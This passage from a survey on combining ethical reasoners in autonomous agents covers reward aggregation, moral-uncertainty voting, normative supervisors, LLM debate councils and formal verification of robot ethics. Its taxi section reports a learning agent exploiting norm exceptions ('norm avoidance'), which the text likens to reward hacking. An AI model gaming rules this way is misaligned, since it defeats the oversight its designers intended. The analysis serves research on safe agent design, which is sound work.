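Unlike the governor written in Jason, this method doesn't require developers to pick multipliers, and an engineer can trace each region back to the cases that produced it. However, someone still has to assign the numbers for each duty. The method also relies on dilemmas about which ethicists agree, so it extends their agreement to similar cases but helps little where they disagree.

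### Several judges that supply the reward

In *A Multi-Agent Approach to Combine Reasoning and Learning for an Ethical Behavior*, Chaput, Duval and colleagues (2021) gave each moral value its own judging agent. Their learning agents are the households, offices and schools in a simulated electricity grid. At each step, every building sets six quantities, including how much energy to take from the local grid and how much to buy from the national one. The national grid's energy comes from more polluting sources, according to *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* (2023), which uses the same kind of simulation.

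The four judges stand for security of supply (the building's own comfort), affordability, inclusiveness (equal comfort across buildings) and environmental sustainability. Each is a simplified version of Cointe and colleagues' judgement process, and it assesses actions after a building has taken them:

1. The judge labels each of the six quantities moral, immoral or neutral. For example, a sustainability rule might label buying more than 100 watts from the national grid immoral.
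2. It divides the number of moral labels by the number of moral and immoral labels together. If every label is neutral, the score is 0.5.
3. The system averages the judges' scores and sends the result to the building as its reward.
4. The building updates its policy.

With three quantities and two judges, one judge might return moral, neutral and neutral, and the other immoral, immoral and moral. The first judge's score is 1/1 = 1 and the second's is 1/3, so the reward is about 0.67.

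Counting labels discards information about how far an action is from the threshold. Under the sustainability rule above, buying 101 watts and buying 2,000 watts are equally immoral, so cutting a large purchase doesn't improve that judge's reward unless the purchase falls below the threshold. Averaging also hides conflict between judges, since a reward of 0.5 could mean that both returned 0.5 or that one returned 1 and the other 0. In tests with two numerical rewards and no judges, Chaput's group also tried multiplying the rewards. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 then give 0.09 instead of an average of 0.5, so a good result on one value cannot make up for a terrible result on the other.

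Chaput and colleagues report that the method worked on small and medium grids, and that the buildings adapted when the researchers added or removed moral rules. They tested one of their learning algorithms separately, using numerical rewards that changed twice during a run to simulate shifts in society's values. With 26 buildings and a year's pattern of energy needs, the algorithm averaged 0.89, where 1 is the best possible score, compared with 0.77 for DDPG and 0.63 for MADDPG, two standard deep-learning methods. This comparison does not test different ways of combining moral values, because the baselines differ only in how they learn.

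A high reward also shows only that the buildings satisfied the rules as written. Chaput and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees moral compliance, and they suggest that the judges could settle conflicts by argument or negotiation.

### Theories that vote on each action

Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman kept the ethical theories separate until the moment of choice. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020), they compared voting systems for an agent that divides its credence among several theories. Each theory scores events by its own standard, and the agent learns a forecast of the total future score that each action will bring under that theory. Such a forecast is called a Q-value. The standard way to learn one, Q-learning, updates it after every action:

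Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the score just received, s′ is the new situation, and the maximum covers every action a′ available there. The learning rate α controls how far the forecast moves, and γ controls how much weight future scores get. For example, with an old forecast of 10, a score of 2, a best next forecast of 20, α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the new forecast is 10 + 0.1 × (2 + 18 − 10) = 11.

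Ecoffet and Lehman proposed two voting schemes. In one, Nash voting, each theory is represented by an agent that gets votes in proportion to the theory's credence and learns how to use them, given how the other agents use theirs. This gives each theory its fair share of influence, but it can miss a compromise such as the thermal camera, because each agent does best by voting for its own theory's preferred option.

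The other scheme adapts variance voting to sequences of decisions. For each theory, it takes an action's Q-value, subtracts the average for the current situation, and divides by the theory's typical spread over many situations. Unlike the rescaling in the bathroom example, this gives a theory more influence when the choice of action matters more under that theory.

Suppose a utilitarian theory has a typical spread of 5, a duty-based theory has a typical spread of 1, and each has a credence of 0.5. They disagree about two actions, A and B.

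| | Utilitarian Q-values (A, B) | Duty-based Q-values (A, B) | Weighted votes (A, B) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low stakes for utilitarianism | 6, 4 | −2, 0 | −0.4, 0.4 | B |
| High stakes for utilitarianism | 20, 0 | −2, 0 | 0.5, −0.5 | A |

In the first row, the utilitarian vote for A is (6 − 5)/5 = 0.2 and the duty-based vote is (−2 + 1)/1 = −1, which gives 0.5 × (0.2 − 1) = −0.4. In the second row, the utilitarian vote rises to (20 − 10)/5 = 2. If the agent used the spread within each decision, both rows would be ties.

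Learning adds a problem that does not arise in a single decision. The maximum in the update formula assumes that the theory used for the forecast will also choose the next action, but another theory may win that vote. For example, the bathroom robot might have to deceive the daughter to get the code for a locked door. The utilitarian theory votes for the lie because its forecast assumes that the robot will then go in. At the door, the duty-based theory wins and the robot stays out, so the lie achieves nothing. Ecoffet and Lehman called this an illusion of control. The remedy is to learn from the action the agent takes next, instead of the one the theory ranks highest.

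The experiments used four small grid worlds derived from the trolley problem, in which the trolley moves one square to the right at each step. Depending on the version, the agent can operate a switch or push a large man onto the tracks, and the number of people in danger varies. The designers supplied the theories' scores and the credences, so the tests show how the voting schemes behave with those numbers. Each theory's judgment must also take the form of a number at each step, even if the theory consists of absolute prohibitions.

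Few papers in this literature compare combination rules with each other. Vishwanath and colleagues found that research teams rarely shared test environments and generally compared their systems with baselines that did not try to represent ethics. Some later work on moral uncertainty, such as Kolker and colleagues' planner, has moved away from voting.

### Avatars that judge violations during training

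In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Benoît Alcaraz combined a modified Jiminy with a learning agent. The original Jiminy advises an agent before it acts, but in Alcaraz's version the stakeholders' avatars judge the result afterwards. They debate whether a norm applies, not what the agent should do.

His main example is a self-driving taxi with two stakeholders, the taxi company and law enforcement. The taxi has stopped on a city road next to a nearly empty car park, and a norm forbids stopping on the road. The company's avatar argues that taxis are exempt. The law enforcement avatar replies that the exemption doesn't apply when there is parking nearby. This defeats the company's argument, so the norm applies and the taxi receives a violation signal of −1. It would have received 0 if it had complied or if the exemption had applied.

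The taxi learns two sets of Q-values, one for the reward from its task and one for violations. When it chooses an action, it first discards every action that does not have the best violation forecast, then takes the highest reward among the rest. Alcaraz illustrates this with a taxi that has a customer waiting by the road:

| Action | Forecast reward | Forecast violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | −1 |
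| Drive to the parking space at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive there at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive there at 70 km/h | 80 | −1 |

The taxi drives at 50 km/h. If a violation only subtracted 30 points from the reward, stopping on the road would have the highest score, at 70. Alcaraz keeps the two forecasts separate because a large enough reward could otherwise outweigh any violation.

The system resolves an unsettled debate in favour of the agent. If two arguments attack each other and no ranking of the stakeholders decides between them, the system does not treat the norm as accepted, so breaking it is not a violation. This keeps the signal simple, but it lets a stakeholder suspend a prohibition by producing a stalemate. A designer worried about serious harm would probably want the opposite default.

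Alcaraz tested the system on a 10-by-10 grid with three norms, which prohibited driving on the pavement, speeding and stopping on the road. Training took 2 million steps, or about ten minutes on an ordinary processor. The trained taxi committed no violations and scored 77, while the best possible score without violations was 79. It lost the two points because it could not predict exactly when morning would end. The company's exemption did not cover taxis that were out of service in the morning, so the taxi moved back instead of picking up its passenger.

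In a second version, waiting without a passenger carried no penalty. The taxi reached the best possible score of 140.5, again without violations, by waiting until evening to collect its passenger. The company's rules treated a taxi carrying a passenger in the evening as late, and lateness created an exception to the speed limit. Nobody had intended the exception as a reason to delay. Alcaraz calls this "norm avoidance" and compares it to reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward in a way its designers did not want. He also tests ways to limit norm avoidance in a separate set of small simulated problems.

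Another version of the taxi tolerated one expected violation and took a shortcut across the pavement, while the strict taxi stayed on the road. Some tolerance is useful because learned forecasts are never exact, and a strict agent might reject a much better action over a difference of 0.001 in expected violations. But a tolerance large enough to cover a whole violation again lets the agent break norms to gain reward.

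Both agents that Alcaraz compared used his architecture, so the results do not show what the debate adds. In an environment this small, a programmer could write the outcome of the debate as one rule, such as "do not stop on the road unless you are a taxi in service with no parking nearby". The avatars would be more useful where many stakeholders contributed exceptions that nobody could easily combine by hand.

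Once the taxi has learned its policy, it no longer needs the avatars. The operator can then remove them, which keeps the stakeholders' private information out of the vehicle. After an accident, investigators could reconnect them to find out which norms applied. However, the taxi cannot follow a new norm until someone retrains it, whereas the original Jiminy could use one as soon as a stakeholder supplied it.

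### Learning the reasons

Lisa Dargasz's architecture, in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, learns which facts are moral reasons. In her example, a robot has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. It might push people into the river if it collides with them, and others might fall in by accident. Anyone in the water will drown unless the robot rescues them.

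The robot represents reasons as default rules, following the philosopher John Horty. A default rule holds unless a stronger one overrides it:

- δ₁: if someone is in the water, rescue them.
- δ₂: if someone is on the bridge, do not push them off.

The robot may start without δ₁ and continue its delivery while someone drowns. A "moral judge", which could be a group of stakeholders, then tells the robot that it had a reason to attempt a rescue, and the robot adds δ₁. From feedback on cases where both rules apply, it learns which has priority. Separate modules carry out the obligations. One blocks actions that would push somebody off, and a neural network learns to perform rescues.

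The update changes an explicit rule instead of a table of forecasts, so people can read what the robot has learned. Dargasz reports that the first prototype learned the reasons from feedback and acted on the resulting obligations in simulated bridge worlds. She compared the prototype with a method that combines moral and practical rewards, and found limitations in both her architecture and its implementation.

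The moral judge in these tests was itself a rule-based program, so the robot only had to recover rules that somebody had already written. This is easier than learning from people who contradict one another. If two stakeholders gave opposite feedback about which rule has priority, they would have to agree before the robot could learn a consistent order. The architecture has only one reasoner, so it cannot represent each stakeholder's view separately.

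The rules also ignore numbers and probabilities, an objection that Dargasz discusses. If δ₁ has priority, the robot may push a person off the bridge to reach someone who is drowning. She describes this as arguably sound reasoning, but the person it pushes is then in the same danger. By themselves, the two rules would also let the robot push three people in to rescue one, because they ignore how many people are on the bridge.

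### Language models as a council

With a large language model, a designer can add an ethical reasoner by writing a prompt. One copy of the model could argue as a utilitarian, another as a Kantian, and a third could arbitrate. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (Giovannelli and Kent, 2026) describes a related system, CHAL, for questions on which a better argument can always overturn a position.

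CHAL has a council of language-model agents and an adjudicator. Each council member states its position as a thesis with supporting claims, evidence, assumptions and definitions, and gives most of these parts a strength from 0 to 1. No claim may be stronger than its weakest support. The members then attack one another's positions, the adjudicator assesses the exchanges, and the members revise their beliefs. The strength of a thesis with n claims is, by default,

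average claim strength × n / (n + 1)

A thesis with one claim of strength 0.9 therefore has a strength of 0.9 × 1/2 = 0.45, while a thesis with four claims of strength 0.7 has 0.7 × 4/5 = 0.56. The formula favors theses with more claims, which is questionable in ethics because a single decisive objection, such as that the patient has refused the treatment, would score lower than several moderately good considerations.

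Giovannelli and Kent offer twelve "epistemic personas" for the council members, which differ in their standards of evidence rather than their ethics. The adjudicator has the ethical system, one of six, so it makes the ethical judgement, as the arbiter does in Dennis and Fisher's design. In Giovannelli and Kent's experiments, the adjudicator's value system determined the overall course of the debate, while a diverse council helped the members refine their beliefs. A designer who wants several ethical theories to influence the outcome cannot ensure this just by adding council members, because the adjudicator's theory might still decide it.

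Giovannelli and Kent cite research in which a simple majority vote accounted for most of the gains that others had attributed to debate between language models. Other research they cite found that exchanging arguments does not, by itself, make the models more accurate on average. If the models have a 70% chance of being right before a round, their expected accuracy afterwards is still 70%, although accuracy may rise or fall in a particular debate. The models also tend to become more confident as the rounds go on. These findings come from tasks with known answers. Ethical questions usually have no answer key, so it would be even harder to notice that a council had become more confident without becoming more accurate.

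Whether copies of one model count as independent reasoners depends on why the designer wants several. If the purpose is to catch errors, the copies need to make different mistakes. Three independent reasoners that are each right 80% of the time produce a correct majority 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80% of the time. More generally, when a system averages n equally reliable scores whose errors have a correlation of ρ, they are worth about

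n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent scores. With six copies and a correlation of 0.5, that is 6/3.5, or about 1.7. Copies of one model share their training data and their training in how to respond to people, so a designer should measure the correlation before treating agreement as evidence.

Copies meant to represent different ethical theories do not have to be independent in this sense. HERA's reasoners share one model of the situation and still apply different criteria. But a copy told to reason as a Kantian does have to reason as one. Giovannelli and Kent warn that language models acquire values in training that prompts can steer but not remove, and that giving ethics a weight of zero would not make the result neutral. A Kantian prompt might therefore produce Kantian vocabulary but the model's usual conclusion. Designers could check for this with cases such as Bob's flowers, where HERA's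 Kantian test forbids a gift that harms nobody. If the Kantian and utilitarian copies both approve the gift for the same reason, the system may have only one ethical reasoner despite the different prompts.

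## Verifying and explaining the combined decision

Designers can test a language model on cases such as Bob's flowers, but the tests cover only the cases they thought of. If an agent's ethical reasoning is a small program with explicit rules, designers can instead use model checking, which automatically explores every possible execution of a model of the program and checks whether a stated property always holds. This is one reason *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) recommends leaving an autonomous system's high-level decisions to symbolic components such as BDI agents.

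The designers still have to state a property to verify. They can't use "the agent always does the right thing" for a dilemma on which people disagree, because nobody can specify the correct output.

### Two kinds of property

Dennis and Fisher identify two kinds of property that designers can state without solving the dilemmas. An implementation property requires the agent to follow its stated ethical rule, often by always choosing the least unethical option under that rule. Checking it tests whether engineers built the system correctly. A scenario property requires the agent to do what people agree it should do in a particular situation, such as a house fire, which tests whether the engineers built the right system.

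Scenario properties can be necessary even after stakeholders have approved the rules. Dennis and Fisher's example is the smart home that would not evacuate, whose model many people could have approved.

### A ranked policy for uncrewed aircraft

In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues describe ETHAN, a BDI programming language they tested on simulated emergencies for uncrewed aircraft. They assume that the aircraft's ordinary plans are ethical. If none of these plans applies, or those the agent has tried have failed, the agent requests new ones from an external planner. The planner labels each new plan with the ethical principles it might violate, and the agent chooses a plan using its ethical policy.

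The policy is a total order on the principles, so for any two principles, either one is worse to violate or they are equally serious. The policy for civilian aircraft ranks harming people as worst, followed by harming animals, damaging the aircraft and damaging property. Given two plans, the agent prefers the one whose worst violation is less serious. If the worst violations are equally serious, it compares the number of violations at that rank and then at lower ranks.

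In one scenario, the aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up on a runway. The principles have ranks from 1 to 4, where 4 is the worst to violate.

| Route | What the aircraft might damage or hit | Worst rank |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | Itself (1), runway lights (2) | 2 |
| Turn right | Itself (1), a member of staff (3) | 3 |
| Continue straight on | A crewed aircraft (4) | 4 |

Dennis and colleagues used model checking to verify that the agent, as implemented, behaves unethically only when it has no more ethical plan available. *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) adds the qualification that the agent chooses the most ethical plan "to the best of its beliefs".

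An agent can satisfy this property with a badly wrong policy. The printed program for the brake failure assigns 4 to damaging the aircraft itself and 1 to hitting the crewed aircraft, although the accompanying definition treats 4 as the worst rank. An agent that followed the definition would continue straight towards the crewed aircraft and still be choosing the best plan according to its policy. The reported agent turned left, so its code presumably read the numbers the other way, but only a scenario property would expose such a mistake.

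Dennis and Fisher used model checking to verify how an aircraft chooses an emergency landing site. The aircraft could land in an empty field, on an empty public road, in a field with overhead power lines or in a field with people in it. Each site is either available or not, which gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations. They confirmed that, in every combination, the aircraft lands on the road only if the empty field is unavailable, and so on for the other sites.

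The policy ranks the road and the power lines equally, because both plans carry the label "damage property". It also ignores probability and severity, so once the planner labels a route a risk to people, a one-in-a-million chance of bruising somebody counts as much as a certain death.

### A robot that follows Asimov's laws

An earlier verification of Winfield's consequence engine, reported by Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, showed how easily a model can differ from the real program. According to Bremner and colleagues, the verification required rewriting the system in two special-purpose languages. A model on a 5-by-5 grid then gave very different probabilities from the experiments with robots.

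Bremner and colleagues therefore wrote their ethical layer as a BDI program in Python, which many roboticists already use, and built a translator that converts the program into a form the model checker can explore.

1. The robot's ordinary controller proposes tasks, which in this case are places to walk to.
2. A simulator predicts the result of each task, including how close the human and the robot would come to danger.
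3. If every task would leave the human too close to danger, the BDI decision module asks a planner for new ones. The planner suggests three points where the robot could intercept the human.
4. The simulator evaluates the new tasks, and the decision module selects the best of all the tasks.
5. A recorder logs the data and the reasoning.

The decision module compares tasks by Asimov's three laws, which rank human safety first, obedience second and the robot's own safety third. Bremner and colleagues chose the laws as a familiar test code and acknowledge their obvious shortcomings. The comparison uses thresholds, so if two tasks both keep the human at least 1.5 metres from danger, for example, they tie on the first law and the module compares them by the second. Engineers can switch on two more rules, which break any remaining ties by the robot's waiting time or walking distance.

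Bremner and colleagues tested the ethical layer with two NAO humanoid robots in a 3 by 2.5 metre arena. One robot ran the layer, and the other stood in for a human. The arena contained a dangerous object, A, and a safe object, B.

| What the "human" did | The robot's original destination | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|
| Stood still | A, as its own goal | Went to B |
| Stood still | A, on the human's orders | Went to A |
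| Walked towards A | B, as its own goal | Intercepted the human, then went to B |
| Walked towards A | A, on the human's orders | Intercepted the human, then went to A |
| Walked towards A, with the tie-breaking rules on | B, as its own goal | Intercepted the human closer to A, then went to B |

Each row reports a single trial. Bremner and colleagues describe these trials as representative of several, but give no success rate. The conditions were also favourable, since four cameras tracked the robots and objects, and the robot did not have to work out which object was dangerous. Even so, the simulator predicted walking times inaccurately, and in two of the three rescues the robot reached the human from the side instead of meeting it on its path. The robot still stopped the human because it revised its plan about once a second.

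### What the model checker proved about the robot

For the proof, Bremner and colleagues replaced the simulator with an artificial environment that could return any result. For each pair of tasks and each law, it could report that either task was better or that they tied. The model checker explored every combination and tested three properties of the selected task:

- If the task puts the human in significant danger, the alternative would put the human in greater danger.
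- If the task leaves the robot further from where the human ordered it to go, the alternative would put the human in more danger.
- If the task puts the robot in more danger, the alternative would either leave it much further from where it was ordered to go or put the human in much more danger.

With two tasks, the model had 1,192 states, and each property took 43 to 52 seconds to verify on a desktop computer. With three tasks, the checker was still running after a week, so the researchers stopped it. They then assumed that comparisons were consistent. For example, if task 1 is safer than task 2 and task 2 is safer than task 3, then task 1 is safer than task 3. With this assumption, the three-task model had 1,708,076 states, and each of the three proofs took 64 to 76 hours.

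All three properties concern a task that the robot has selected, so a robot that never selected anything would satisfy them. Bremner and colleagues therefore also checked that the robot eventually selects a task. They proved this in about three days under the consistency assumption. Without that assumption, the property quickly failed because the comparisons could be circular, leaving no best task.

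The assumption is reasonable for this robot, because a ranking by distance cannot be circular and the laws have a fixed order. It would be risky for an arbiter that compared options in pairs by majority vote, because the resulting ranking can be circular even when every reasoner is consistent. Bremner and colleagues also mention a method that monitors such assumptions while a robot is in use and can react when they do not hold.

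The proof covers three tasks, but in the rescue trials the robot compared five (the two objects and three interception points). Bremner and colleagues consider three sufficient because the planner adds three. The result should carry over to five, since the best of five consistently ranked tasks also beats each of the others in a pairwise comparison, but the model checker did not establish this. The proof also doesn't show that 1.5 metres is a safe distance. The checker was given only the outcomes of comparisons, so the three properties would also hold with a threshold of 15 centimetres.

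### Juno in changing contexts

The proof about evacuation for Juno concerns a scenario property. Dennis and colleagues write it as

□(B(fire) → ◇D(evacuate))

Here □ means "always", B(fire) means the agent believes there is a fire, ◇ means "eventually", and D(evacuate) means the agent attempts an evacuation. The formula sets no deadline, so it does not rule out a long delay. Dennis and colleagues do not report how many states the checker explored or how long the proof took.

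The result for the Kantian agent probably depends on two reasoners, because in tests the utilitarian reasoner chose among the actions that the Kantian one permitted. If the verified agent used the same arrangement, the proof covers the combined decision.

Juno also has an implementation property that follows from its reasoning cycle. Apart from doing nothing, the agent only carries out actions that its ethical reasoner permits. A home that did nothing during a fire would satisfy this property but violate the one about evacuation. When a property fails, the model checker returns a counterexample, such as a particular sequence of contexts. Dennis and colleagues suggest that this could help users who change the home's settings understand and correct the problem.

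### What separate modules make easier to check

Dennis and Fisher proposed checking an arbiter separately from its evidence, and Bremner and colleagues' proof shows the benefit. The proof covers every consistent set of simulator results, so an engineer could install a better simulator without repeating the proof, provided the new simulator's results took the same form.

But a correct arbiter can still choose wrongly if given incorrect evidence. The robot's simulator assumes that people walk in a straight line towards an object. If someone heading for the safe object was about to turn towards the dangerous one, the simulator would predict no danger. The robot would carry on with its own task, and its decision would satisfy all three properties. Similarly, if ETHAN's planner failed to detect a person in a field, the agent might land there without violating its policy.

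A proof about the ethical module may also show little about what the whole system does. In *An Agent-based architecture with support to Ethical Decisions*, Alves, Dennis and Fisher designed an ethical agent that advises the agent driving a car. If a pedestrian hurries across the road while the car has a green light, the ethical agent gives the pedestrian's safety a utility of 10 and obedience to the traffic rules a utility of 9, so it recommends braking. The driving agent may dismiss this recommendation. If two plans have equal utilities, the ethical agent warns the human driver to take over. A proof that its advice was always correct would therefore not show that the car brakes or that the driver responds in time. Alves and colleagues had not yet implemented or verified the design.

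Adding reasoners also increases the number of cases to check. Suppose each reasoner sends the arbiter a ranking of the options, with ties allowed. Two options can be ranked in 3 ways, and three options in 13. The table shows how many combinations of rankings the arbiter could receive.

| Options | Rankings from one reasoner | Combinations with three reasoners | Combinations with four reasoners |
|---|---|---|---|
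| 2 | 3 | 27 | 81 |
| 3 | 13 | 2,197 | 28,561 |
| 4 | 75 | 421,875 | 31,640,625 |
| 5 | 541 | 158,340,421 | 85,662,167,761 |

With three options, a privacy reasoner added to an existing set multiplies the number of combinations by 13. With five options, it multiplies the number by 541. (A model checker's state count will differ, because the model includes intermediate steps and the checker can merge identical states.)

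Simpler reports reduce the growth. In the smart home with four reasoners that return yes, no or maybe, the arbiter can receive only 3⁴ = 81 combinations, and a fifth reasoner would raise this to 243. But simpler reports give the arbiter less information for finding a compromise. Engineers could instead write a mathematical proof from the arbiter's rules, and the proof could cover any number of options. A person may have to guide the proof, whereas Bremner and colleagues' method is automatic once a programmer has supplied the program, its possible inputs and the properties.

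### Explaining why one verdict prevailed

Dennis and Fisher write that people may put up with a satnav that chooses strange routes without explanation, but are less likely to accept an unexplained violation of their privacy. An arbiter can explain its decisions accurately if it records its reasoning as it makes them. Bremner and colleagues' recorder stores the options, the simulator's scores, the agent's beliefs, the rule applied and the result of each comparison, all with time stamps.

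The log of the first rescue trial, for example, supports an explanation based on the robot's beliefs. The robot believed that the human was heading for the dangerous object. Two interception points would keep the human far enough away, and the robot chose the one that was safer for itself. It did not compare how far each point was from its own destination, because nobody had ordered it to go there. This explanation does not establish that the human was really in danger, or justify putting human safety above obedience.

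An arbiter's combination rule determines what it can accurately explain about a decision. If the rule ranks considerations in a fixed order, the arbiter can name the highest-ranked one that separated the options. GenEth can state how two actions compared on each duty and cite the part of its learned principle that favoured one of them. With a weighted sum, there may be no prevailing verdict. For example, when the bathroom robot maximised expected choiceworthiness, it chose the thermal camera, which was no theory's first choice. An accurate explanation would give each theory's contribution to the camera's total and compare that total with the other options' totals.

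The arbiter in the Jason framework has less to report. In the bathroom case, it could truthfully report that calling the daughter scored higher than waiting, but not that calling was better than using the camera, because neither reasoner had mentioned the camera. In the radiation simulation, an honest explanation of how ties were broken would cite the order of the messages, though a user might expect an ethical reason.

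### Which guarantees extend to learned components

These proofs extend most easily to systems that learn explicit rules. Dennis and Fisher note that existing verification techniques also apply when a system learns ethics in symbolic form, such as a set of norms. Engineers could in principle check GenEth's inequalities or the default rules in Dargasz's architecture after training. The proof would cover decisions based on those rules, but not the neural network that carries out a rescue in Dargasz's design.

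A learned component can also supply options or evidence to an arbiter that engineers have verified. ETHAN's designers had this arrangement in mind, because planning and learning systems are themselves hard to verify. If the proof covers every possible report, the arbiter will apply its rule correctly whether a report comes from a simulator or a neural network. However, the proof does not show that the network's report is true.

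Dennis and Fisher think formal verification may currently be out of reach for agents whose ethical behaviour is entirely learned. Existing methods for learned systems give probabilistic results that depend on strong assumptions. Designers can still use scenario properties as tests, for example by simulating thousands of fires and counting how often the agent evacuates. A perfect score would be evidence that the agent behaves well in similar fires, but it would not prove that the agent does so in all of them. Explanations from a learned arbiter also need checking, because a language model can write a plausible reason for its choice even if that reason did not produce the choice.

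An agent may also keep learning its users' values after deployment. Dennis and Fisher suggest that it could recheck its rules against standard scenarios and flag any preference that appears to conflict with standard ethics. Such checks would have to be much smaller than the proofs for three tasks, which took days.

*Formal Raising* (2026) proposes using formal methods for ethical verification throughout an AI system's development, with configurable priorities that resolve conflicts and come with explanations. It also discusses work by Priya and Rao, who used a logic of obligations over time to examine loan-prediction systems and COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. These systems make predictions about people, so the results do not show that an agent with several learned ethical reasoners would combine their verdicts correctly.

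## Where the ethical reasoning can sit, inside the agent and outside it

Where designers put the ethical reasoning determines which decisions reach the arbiter, and a proof about the arbiter covers only those decisions. Designers can build the reasoning into the process that generates plans, or place it between the planner and the motors. They can also leave it to a separate machine, or to a person who reviews the robot's proposed actions.

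### What counts as embedded

Authors use "embedded" in several senses. An interviewer for Robohub called Arkin's governor a "hybrid embedded ethics framework", although the governor is separate from the controller it checks. In another Robohub interview, the AI researcher Joanna Bryson used the word for physical location, contrasting AI embedded in an object with AI that reaches it through the cloud. *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, describes a supervisor that is embedded in an agent and checks the agent's actions against an "external norm base". "External" refers to where the norms are stored, while the reasoning runs inside the agent.

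As defined so far, ethical reasoning is embedded if it runs as part of the agent while the agent is deciding, regardless of who wrote the norms or which computer runs it. Arkin's governor is therefore embedded. It would be external if a hospital ran it as a separate service and robots from several makers needed its permission to act.

### In the agent's deliberation or beside it

Slocombe and Dennis (2021), in *Enforcing Machine Ethics*, compare governors in computer science with the "governor module" in Martha Wells's *Murderbot Diaries*, a series of science fiction stories. They distinguish three points at which a module could intervene. Suppose the robot outside the bathroom could film the woman with an ordinary camera:

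- If the module acts when the robot conceives of actions, filming never appears among the options.
- If it acts on what the robot desires, filming is an option but the robot does not prefer it.
- If it acts on what the robot performs, the robot can choose to film, and the module blocks the camera.

The first two belong to the agent's own deliberation. A module "in front of" the decision-making has to evaluate every possible action before the agent considers anything else, which could take a lot of computing power. A module "adjacent to" the decision-making only has to approve or reject the actions the agent suggests. Slocombe and Dennis point out that an agent could still function if someone removed an adjacent module, but could not think at all without a module that was part of all its thinking.

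Arkin's ethical governor and Bremner and colleagues' ethical layer both sit inside the agent, next to its main controller, but they can do more than approve or reject proposed actions. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) applies the governor to robot arms.

Slocombe and Dennis note that a layer kept simple for ease of analysis may lack context. A rule against killing is easy to check, but a layer that may allow one death to prevent fifty needs a model of the situation about as good as that of the system it supervises.

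### In the operating system

In *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2015) propose an ethical substrate, a layer between all the robot's higher-level software and its sensors and motors. No other software can bypass this layer, and it has to approve every action the robot plans. Ideally, it also checks every change to the software, because engineers may install a module whose makers never thought about ethics.

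Their example is a hospital robot with a new module for empathy. The robot is caring for a poor patient, and its software contains the following:

- The empathy module says that the robot must take care of the patient's needs.
- An information module says that the patient needs money, and that the robot has no legal way to get any.
- The robot's general knowledge says that meeting this need means giving the patient money. To have money, the robot must sell drugs or do something legal, and selling drugs is illegal.
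- The robot's designers have forbidden illegal acts.

Together, these statements require the robot to sell drugs and forbid it to do so. Whether a check finds the contradiction depends on which statements it includes. Let K<sub>R</sub> be what the robot knows and D<sub>R</sub> its own lists of obligatory, optional and forbidden things, and let K<sub>M</sub> and D<sub>M</sub> be the same for a module M. A check of one module asks whether

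K<sub>R</sub> ∪ K<sub>M</sub> ∪ D<sub>M</sub> ⊢ ⊥

which means that the combined statements imply a contradiction. The ethical substrate includes the robot's own lists and every other module N:

K<sub>R</sub> ∪ D<sub>R</sub> ∪ K<sub>M</sub> ∪ D<sub>M</sub> ∪ K<sub>N</sub> ∪ D<sub>N</sub> ∪ … ⊢ ⊥

Both modules pass their checks because the empathy module's check leaves out the patient's need for money and the information module's check leaves out the ban on illegal acts. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord found the contradiction by giving the whole set to an automated theorem prover.

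The substrate could then reject the new module, or it could look for the smallest set of changes that restores consistency and pass them on to the modules. But the smallest set of changes may not be a good one. In this example, deleting the ban on illegal acts would remove the contradiction in a single step.

The modules can work in any way, even by choosing at random, as long as each comes with a description of its knowledge and of what it requires or forbids. The check is therefore only as reliable as these descriptions. An empathy module with an incomplete list of obligations could pass the check and still recommend selling drugs.

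Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's laboratory had no access to the operating systems of healthcare or military robots, so instead of building ethical reasoning into an operating system, they were adding a stack of four ethical reasoners to an existing robot platform. A fast, shallow reasoner assesses the situation first. If the situation needs more analysis, the next reasoner searches for a similar past case. If that fails, the stack uses a slower logic of duties and beliefs, and finally a version that can also handle statements about what would have happened otherwise. The platform uses the stack only when the ethical system classifies a situation as ethically charged, so the design does not meet their requirement that every action pass through it.

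A substrate that contained several ethical theories would have a further problem. In a later position paper, *A Partially Synthesized Position on the Automation of Machine Ethics*, Nallur, Dennis and colleagues report Bringsjord and Govindarajulu's view that any two of the main ethical theories are inconsistent with each other. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu were still working on this and had no solution to recommend. If engineers loaded a utilitarian and a Kantian theory as plain statements, the consistency check could fail before anyone installed a faulty module, so the substrate would first need a rule for combining them.

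### A supervisor in the control loop

Neufeld and colleagues put their normative supervisor between the part of a learning agent that works out its situation and the policy that chooses an action. *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of it on the arcade game Pac-Man. The player moves through a maze, eating food pellets and avoiding two ghosts. Eating a "power pellet" scares the ghosts, and Pac-Man can then eat them for 200 points each. The "vegan" version forbids eating the ghosts.

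At each step, the supervisor does the following:

1. It receives the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts, whether each ghost is scared, and the available moves.
2. It translates the norms into terms that apply to these moves. For example, moving north counts as eating a ghost if a scared ghost could reach the same cell.
3. An automated theorem prover works out which moves the norms forbid, and the supervisor removes them.
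4. The policy picks the best remaining move.
5. If every move breaks a norm, the supervisor scores each one by the number of norms applied minus the number defeated, and passes on those with the highest score.

Step 5 also lets designers write norms for situations where a violation is unavoidable. Neufeld and colleagues added a rule that if Pac-Man eats a ghost, it must do so while standing still. When every move risked eating a ghost, the supervisor then recommended only standing still, because moving would have broken both rules.

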